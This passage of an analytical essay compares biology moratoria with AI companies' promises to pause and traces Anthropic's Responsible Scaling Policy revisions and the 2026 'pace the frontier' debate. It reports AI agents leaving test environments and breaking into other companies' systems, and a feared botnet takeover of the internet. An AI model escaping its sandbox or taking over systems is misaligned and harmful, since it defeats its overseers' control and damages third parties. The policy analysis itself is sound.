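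The danger is uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. It could not use many ordinary nutrients, and British government advisers have noted that its reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting cells as well as better at hiding from the immune system. But biologists have largely accepted the warning. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who says "pretty much everyone agrees" on this.

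Scientists have since met in Manchester, Paris and Singapore, most recently in September 2026. Official bodies have mostly offered advice, so restraint still depends mainly on the scientists. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium in 2025, and the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror life could be catastrophic. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July 2026 to prevent anyone anywhere from creating it. *The Economist* has called on governments to agree not to fund such work and to monitor orders for unusual biochemical ingredients.

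Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* correctly says that this moratorium has held so far, but the moratorium has hardly been tested. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, so nobody has yet had to give up something within reach. The scientists also have not restricted the profitable part of the field, which is work on single mirror molecules that cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs. If that work succeeds, it will probably make a whole mirror organism easier to build.

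### The appeal to Asilomar in debates about AI

AI researchers have invoked Asilomar for years. In 2017 a group of them met at the same conference centre to write principles for safe AI, and the organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 put AI on the agenda. Frontier AI companies lack most of the circumstances that helped the biologists.

| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
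|---|---|
| A small field whose members knew one another | Few companies, but in rival countries |
| A public funder that could withhold money | Private investors and paying customers |
| Little commercial value yet | Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more |
| A halt to two types of experiment | A halt to the companies' main work |
| A meeting within months, and a practical safeguard to discuss | No agreed test for when to restart |
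| Credit for publishing results | Reasons to keep methods secret |

The small number of builders is the best point in favour of the comparison. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than a biology laboratory, so an AI pause might be easier to check in that respect. The most serious difference may be the lack of a safeguard. Brenner could offer weakened bacteria as a safeguard, and the biologists could restart once they had them. By Hubinger's account, Anthropic has nothing comparable for a superintelligence, so an AI pause might have to last until somebody found something.

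Mint lists five conditions behind the halt on mirror life. Scientists agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial money was involved, the community was small, no government had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. The column suggests that without all five, some scientists might still be pursuing it. Requiring all five may be too strict as a general rule, because the biologists of 1974 paused while they still disagreed about whether there was any danger. But AI companies are far from meeting the conditions on money and government rivalry, and Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work where economic self-interest was strong.

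The insulin race of 1977 resembles AI development more closely than the pause of 1974 does, because by 1977 the scientists had investors and competitors, and the rules did not bind private companies. Governments could gain power similar to the NIH's control over its grants by requiring a licence to train the largest models, but the restraint would then no longer be voluntary.

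## AI companies' promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

The biologists of 1974 stopped their experiments before working out the safety rules. AI companies have kept building, and several have promised to stop if their models become more dangerous than their safeguards can handle. Anthropic made the first detailed promise of this kind in September 2023. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one, before its models reached the danger levels at which the original would have been hardest to keep.

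### The design of 2023

Anthropic called its four-step safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until the company had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

1. Anthropic names a dangerous ability that a model might acquire, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. This is a capability threshold.
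2. It decides which safeguards a model with that ability would need.
3. It tests its models for the ability at regular intervals.
4. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, Anthropic holds back training or release until they are.

The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for example, combined stronger barriers against misuse with better protection for a model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. As Anthropic (2026) later explained, it left level 4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them when it knew more, so the promise was vaguest about the worst dangers. Even in 2023 the company thought it probably could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone, such as stopping a hostile state from misusing its models. It hoped that governments would see the danger by the time those safeguards were needed and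 would help.

### What the promise achieved

Anthropic says the policy changed what it built. To meet level 3, it developed classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and a model's replies and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks by then, and some companies have since built similar filters. California, New York and the European Union have also begun to require frontier AI companies to publish such frameworks. Some of these changes might have happened without Anthropic.

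Anthropic mostly kept to its rules in the first year. A 2024 review found small lapses, which Anthropic published. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests omitted standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could have made the model look less capable than it was.

More worryingly, Anthropic changed a rule just before it took effect. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating level 3, it decided that level 3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the filters. This may well be correct, but the company did not need outside approval to make the change.

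### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and divided its safeguards into two lists. One covers what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other gives its recommendations for what every frontier AI company should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

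The lists differ most for the most capable systems. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that nobody, including the most powerful states, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model, that no employee, including the chief executive, could do so, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own. Anthropic's own plans for that stage are to pursue ambitious security research, record all critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, assess Claude's behaviour systematically, and publish what it finds. A company could complete all of these useful tasks and still be unable to make the argument.

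Anthropic also promised more openness. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, described as public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways round its biological weapons filters, which it intended to match or beat everyone who had taken part in its bug bounty programme.

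The company gave three reasons for the rewrite.

1. Test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
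2. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth and away from regulation.
3. No company could achieve the highest safeguards alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies.

Ambiguous test results are a reason to improve the tests, or to add safeguards when in doubt, as Anthropic had been doing. The promise to pause was meant for when safeguards were not ready, so being unable to build them is an odd reason to drop it. That reason holds only if rivals would continue even if the company paused.

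Anthropic also made that argument, calling the situation a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, it wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense when AI was advancing so fast and competitors were racing ahead.

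Kaplan's remark describes a prisoner's dilemma. If the companies all fear the same disaster, they may be in a coordination game instead. A credible promise to stop could then persuade rivals to stop too, and withdrawing it would make restraint by every company less likely. Anthropic had more than two years to see whether its promise would have this effect. Its rivals copied the form of its policy, but Anthropic evidently did not believe that they would stop.

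### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when the conduct of Anthropic's competitors would bind it to do more.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
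| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise to delay therefore does not apply in what may be the most common situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

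In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had made a similar reservation in a footnote to its 2024 policy.

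OpenAI's clause keeps its requirements in place unless the company has evidence that a rival is being reckless, while Anthropic's appendix applies the stricter requirements only when the company has evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are being careful. AI companies are secretive, so they will often lack good evidence about one another. Without that evidence, OpenAI's requirements stay in place and Anthropic's stricter ones don't take effect.

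If several companies adopt a clause like OpenAI's, one reckless release would allow all of them to relax their safeguards. Each could then cite the others' weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own further, and standards could fall a long way without any company breaking its own rules.

### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes.

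| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefines the threshold for automated research and states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the company's outside trustees request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefines the threshold for automated research again, and lets Anthropic show complete risk reports to as few as 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

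Some of these changes strengthened outside oversight. Others made the thresholds more exact, which makes it easier to judge whether Anthropic has crossed them. But Anthropic redefined one threshold twice in four months, so that threshold could hardly serve as a fixed limit. Anthropic admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In version 3.4, Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases that the appendix does not cover, but it would be hard to show that the company had not done so.

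### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, included version 3.0 in a list of decisions that he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated purpose. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin complained that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biological material very aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were substantial. They are evidence that Anthropic is willing to give things up, but they do not answer Calvin's complaint about this particular promise.

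Anthropic can fairly say that it always said it would revise the policy, and that it announced the change openly. The critics can answer that the promise would matter only when it was hard to keep, and that competition was the most obvious thing that would make it hard. Anyone who relied on the promise in 2023, for example by joining the company or arguing that regulation could wait, has reason to feel misled even if Anthropic broke no rule.

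Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* he worried that without clear thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the roadmaps and risk reports but pointed out that they still relied largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it thought honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow in practice. This is persuasive if Anthropic really would have broken the old promise, but in that case the promise was never a strong constraint.

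### The threshold of November 2026

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic said that it had reached the threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to make two years' progress in one, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined growth is normally ninefold, and doubled progress would make it 81-fold.

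In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, which supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous results.

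In a 10 November filing for its public share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. Considering expectations is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in test scores. But outsiders can hardly check Anthropic's forecast without seeing it. Zinner notes that the filing did not say which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and found no separate announcement on the company's policy page.

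METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would have shown other companies how to go faster. Publishing the evidence would let the public judge the danger, but it might also increase that danger.

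Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to carry out its own list of tasks, but not to pause. It had promised to delay only if it could show that it was well ahead or that all its competitors were safe. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to provide security beyond level 3 for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, or pause. The comparison isn't exact, since the older threshold concerned what a particular model could do and the November decision concerned models Anthropic had yet to build. The company did postpone training its next model that month, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that it acted "proactively".

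### The rest of the industry

Other companies have made many promises about safety, but few are about stopping. In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 companies. These covered measures such as testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations, but did not include a promise to pause.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept their eight commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

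A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, since a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it kept them. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any. They may have good reasons to keep their security measures private, and some of the 16 build few models of their own. A company with a high score may have done only what it would have done without the promise. The six highest scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, which suggests that the commitments were easiest for companies already working on the subject.

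At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that followed against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a policy older than version 3.0. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. These standards are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by copying what other companies already did.

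Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like halting development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Some had weakened their commitments from one version to the next without clearly justifying the change. The researchers point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat unless the company logs its changes and explains them. Anthropic keeps such a log, which is partly why its retreats are easier to document than other companies'.

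The most recent industry promise came on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a line saying that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. The outside auditors improve on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the companies promised to fix problems rather than to stop at any particular level of danger.

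### What a company can rewrite, and what the law now requires

Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can propose a change to it. The board approves the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees cannot veto changes, and Anthropic does not have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect.

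A promise that a company can rewrite still has some value, because the company has to back down in public, where employees, journalists and rivals will notice. The promise also gives staff something to cite when they ask for time or money, which seems to have helped with the safeguards of May 2025. But the more a company stands to lose by keeping a promise, the stronger the pressure to rewrite it, so the promise is least dependable when the danger and the potential profits are both large. Anthropic could make its promises harder to weaken by giving the trustees a veto, or by having any weaker version take effect only after six months.

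California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company may change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. For a company worth $1 trillion, each such fine would be at most a millionth of its value. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and also makes companies report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

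Neither state sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. Both mainly hold companies to their own written commitments, which gives companies a reason to put less in writing. Anthropic now keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet such legal requirements. Calvin calls it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. If he is right, courts would not enforce the promises that attracted the most attention.

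The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which commits it to giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria and to proceeding with a model only if the risks are acceptable. This is the nearest thing in force to a legal duty to pause, but each company defines acceptable risk for itself.

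## The 2026 call from inside the industry to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone if its safeguards fell behind its models. That September Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed within a day. None of them offered to stop, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new models over the next three months.

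### A request for brakes

On 4 June Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and the co-founder Jack Clark reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted. To test Claude's judgement about research, Anthropic's staff also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of November 2025's best model 51% of the time, and those of April 2026's best model 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions about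 20% of the time. The models were improving quickly, but the test did not show that they had better judgement than the researchers. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts about the warning.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Their wording was more cautious than Nolan (2026) suggested in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, which described their article as urging a global pause. They wrote that a pause would not mean much unless several well-funded companies in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and could each check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to settle what would start and end the pause, and who would decide. If such a system existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause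 when other leading developers verifiably did the same.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,386 signatures by September. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever.

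The signers asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" when AI automates its own development. They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Sutskever thought such measures would work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse.

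OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The next day Sam Altman told reporters he had discussed the need with White House officials, and Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. On 4 September the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote an open letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They wanted the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, because they thought coordinated restraint was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

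### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his alarm at OpenAI's agents. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

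Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models were capable enough for researchers to study these dangers. He believed that even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. His plan had three steps.

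1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

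Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators could make it possible to check a company's promise to go slower, but they do not themselves slow the company down. The steps that would directly limit the pace required other companies and governments to act. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so his plan was milder than the pause Anthropic had discussed in June.

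### Support from rivals

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk also repeated an earlier proposal that competitors should examine one another's models before release. The DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wanted an industry-wide body to test models. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, in The Business Times, reported that he told his followers "the direction is correct" but the details needed work. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as a supporter. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

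Exame's *Trégua dos titãs* (2026), citing The Information, reports that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting regularly since July to discuss a joint safety standards body, so the agreement was less sudden than it looked.

It was also less complete. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse but would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. None of the supporters said how much their own company would slow down.

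### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". When he hosted the signing of the companies' voluntary safety accord on 29 September, he said there would be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place, according to IANS. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Nadella attended but did not sign.

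The administration was still willing to act on particular models. Parekh writes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days. In early August it set up a voluntary security review for advanced models before release, although NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) found its terms unclear. In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident, but it would not limit how fast either country builds AI.

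Some members of Congress wanted much stricter limits than the companies did. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of decisions about the technology. This reaction was predictable, because Amodei wanted the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. He regards the chip controls as protection against an authoritarian rival, but Chinese officials could see them as a sign that the proposal to slow down is part of an effort to keep China behind, as happens in a security dilemma.

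### Could the companies just stop?

AI company leaders who think AI is moving too fast can slow their own work without government permission, because they decide when to train a model, how many chips to use and when to release it. If they ask for a law while training the next model, they get credit for caution without slowing down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, publicly questioned whether their motives were purely altruistic.

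Anthropic had answered part of this in June. It conceded that one company could pause immediately, but said this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change which company led. Amodei added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

These replies explain why one company cannot remove the danger by stopping, but a single company could still go somewhat slower, as Anthropic later showed. If the leaders meant what they said in September, they all preferred joint restraint to a race, so their situation was closer to a coordination game than to a prisoner's dilemma. They would then mainly need a way to check on one another and permission to make an agreement. Permission was an obstacle because American antitrust law restricts agreements between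 competitors to limit what they produce, and it was unclear whether the authorities would allow this one. But the companies could have designed ways to check on one another, as Schulman suggested, without agreeing on any limit.

Amodei also wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei had not explained why he believed Anthropic could build it safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. Mowshowitz also asked whether Amodei would favour a pause that included every country. Anthropic had said in June that it would expect to join such a pause. Amodei may have been rejecting only a pause without China, but his other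 reasons, that AI has great benefits and can be safe, would count against a universal pause too.

### Protection for the largest companies

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's proposals would let the leading companies write the rules and then shut out newcomers, which may not be able to afford the large legal teams that big companies can. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never discussed aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Sacks had made a similar charge in October 2025, when he accused Clark of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies get regulators to serve their interests. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called this a convenient line for Anthropic's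 opponents and thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

The details of Amodei's proposals count against the idea that he mainly wanted protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. A company seeking protection would usually prefer a single weak federal law that overrode state laws and limited lawsuits. His proposed speed limit would also hold back the leading company the most, because it has the most useful new model to set aside. A new company would already need billions of dollars for computing to compete at the frontier, so legal costs would rarely be what kept it out.

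Le Pogam's point about the regulator is harder to answer. An agency that can delay a model can favour one company over another or give in to political pressure. Courts and published criteria would reduce this danger but not remove it.

### The share offering

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his first essay, and a warning that a product is almost too powerful to control can also advertise it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was also winning the race, was close to reporting two profitable quarters in a row, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but argued that the company leading the race should not set the pace.

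Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found that the company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October. The prospectus listed it among the risks to investors, as a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft.

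WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A major index was adding the company that day, which forced many funds to buy. Although the timing looks suspicious, the rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety," according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026). Several founders had also warned about AI years before they had anything to sell. The timing is a good reason to look for evidence in what Anthropic gave up rather than in what Amodei wrote, but it doesn't show whether he was wrong about the danger.

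### A slowdown and China

Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* argues that an agreement with China would in practice slow only the United States, because AI models give off no gas that a satellite could detect and inspectors could not search a huge country without the consent of its authoritarian government. The article compares the idea to the Paris climate agreement, under which, it says, the United States made costly cuts while China went on as before. It adds that slowing AI would delay whatever AI was about to produce, perhaps including a treatment for someone dying of cancer.

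Anthropic agreed in June that checking would be very hard. It wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country that secretly continued while others paused might take the lead. Supporters of pacing can answer that this is why they asked for better tools before asking for an agreement. Amodei also takes seriously the harm that slower progress could do to patients. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer. He thinks the benefits will still arrive quickly even if AI development slows.

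His other answer is that American companies are far enough ahead to be somewhat cautious, especially if the United States keeps advanced chips from China. Whether they are depends on how long the slowdown lasts. By Amodei's account, American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would be shorter than that lead, but the extra year or two he hoped for in September would use it up unless export controls lengthen it or Chinese companies slow down too. Chinese companies might slow down without any agreement if they depend on copying American advances, though nobody knows by how much. York thought Soviet physicists had learned in a similar way from the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952.

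### What the companies did next

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to pass a law and described several voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards what the law would require.

| What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's | Admitted six METR staff, with some limits |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next one | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
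| No training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety has kept up | Put off one training run by at least six weeks, and paused general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better |

The treatment of outside evaluators was the first test of the September promises. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were less restrictive. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can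 require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. Mowshowitz concluded that the companies had done some good but had not given evaluators the full access they had promised.

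Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him as saying that he prefers six to none and wants the number to grow as the models become more capable.

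OpenAI stopped the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Holding back a finished product is a bigger sacrifice for a company than endorsing an essay, but the effect was brief. By 17 November, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Anthropic's best model, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

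Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. These releases did not break any promise, since Amodei had ruled out a halt. But none of the companies has shown that the call to slow down delayed its models.

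On 9 November ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with six countries, including France and Canada. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

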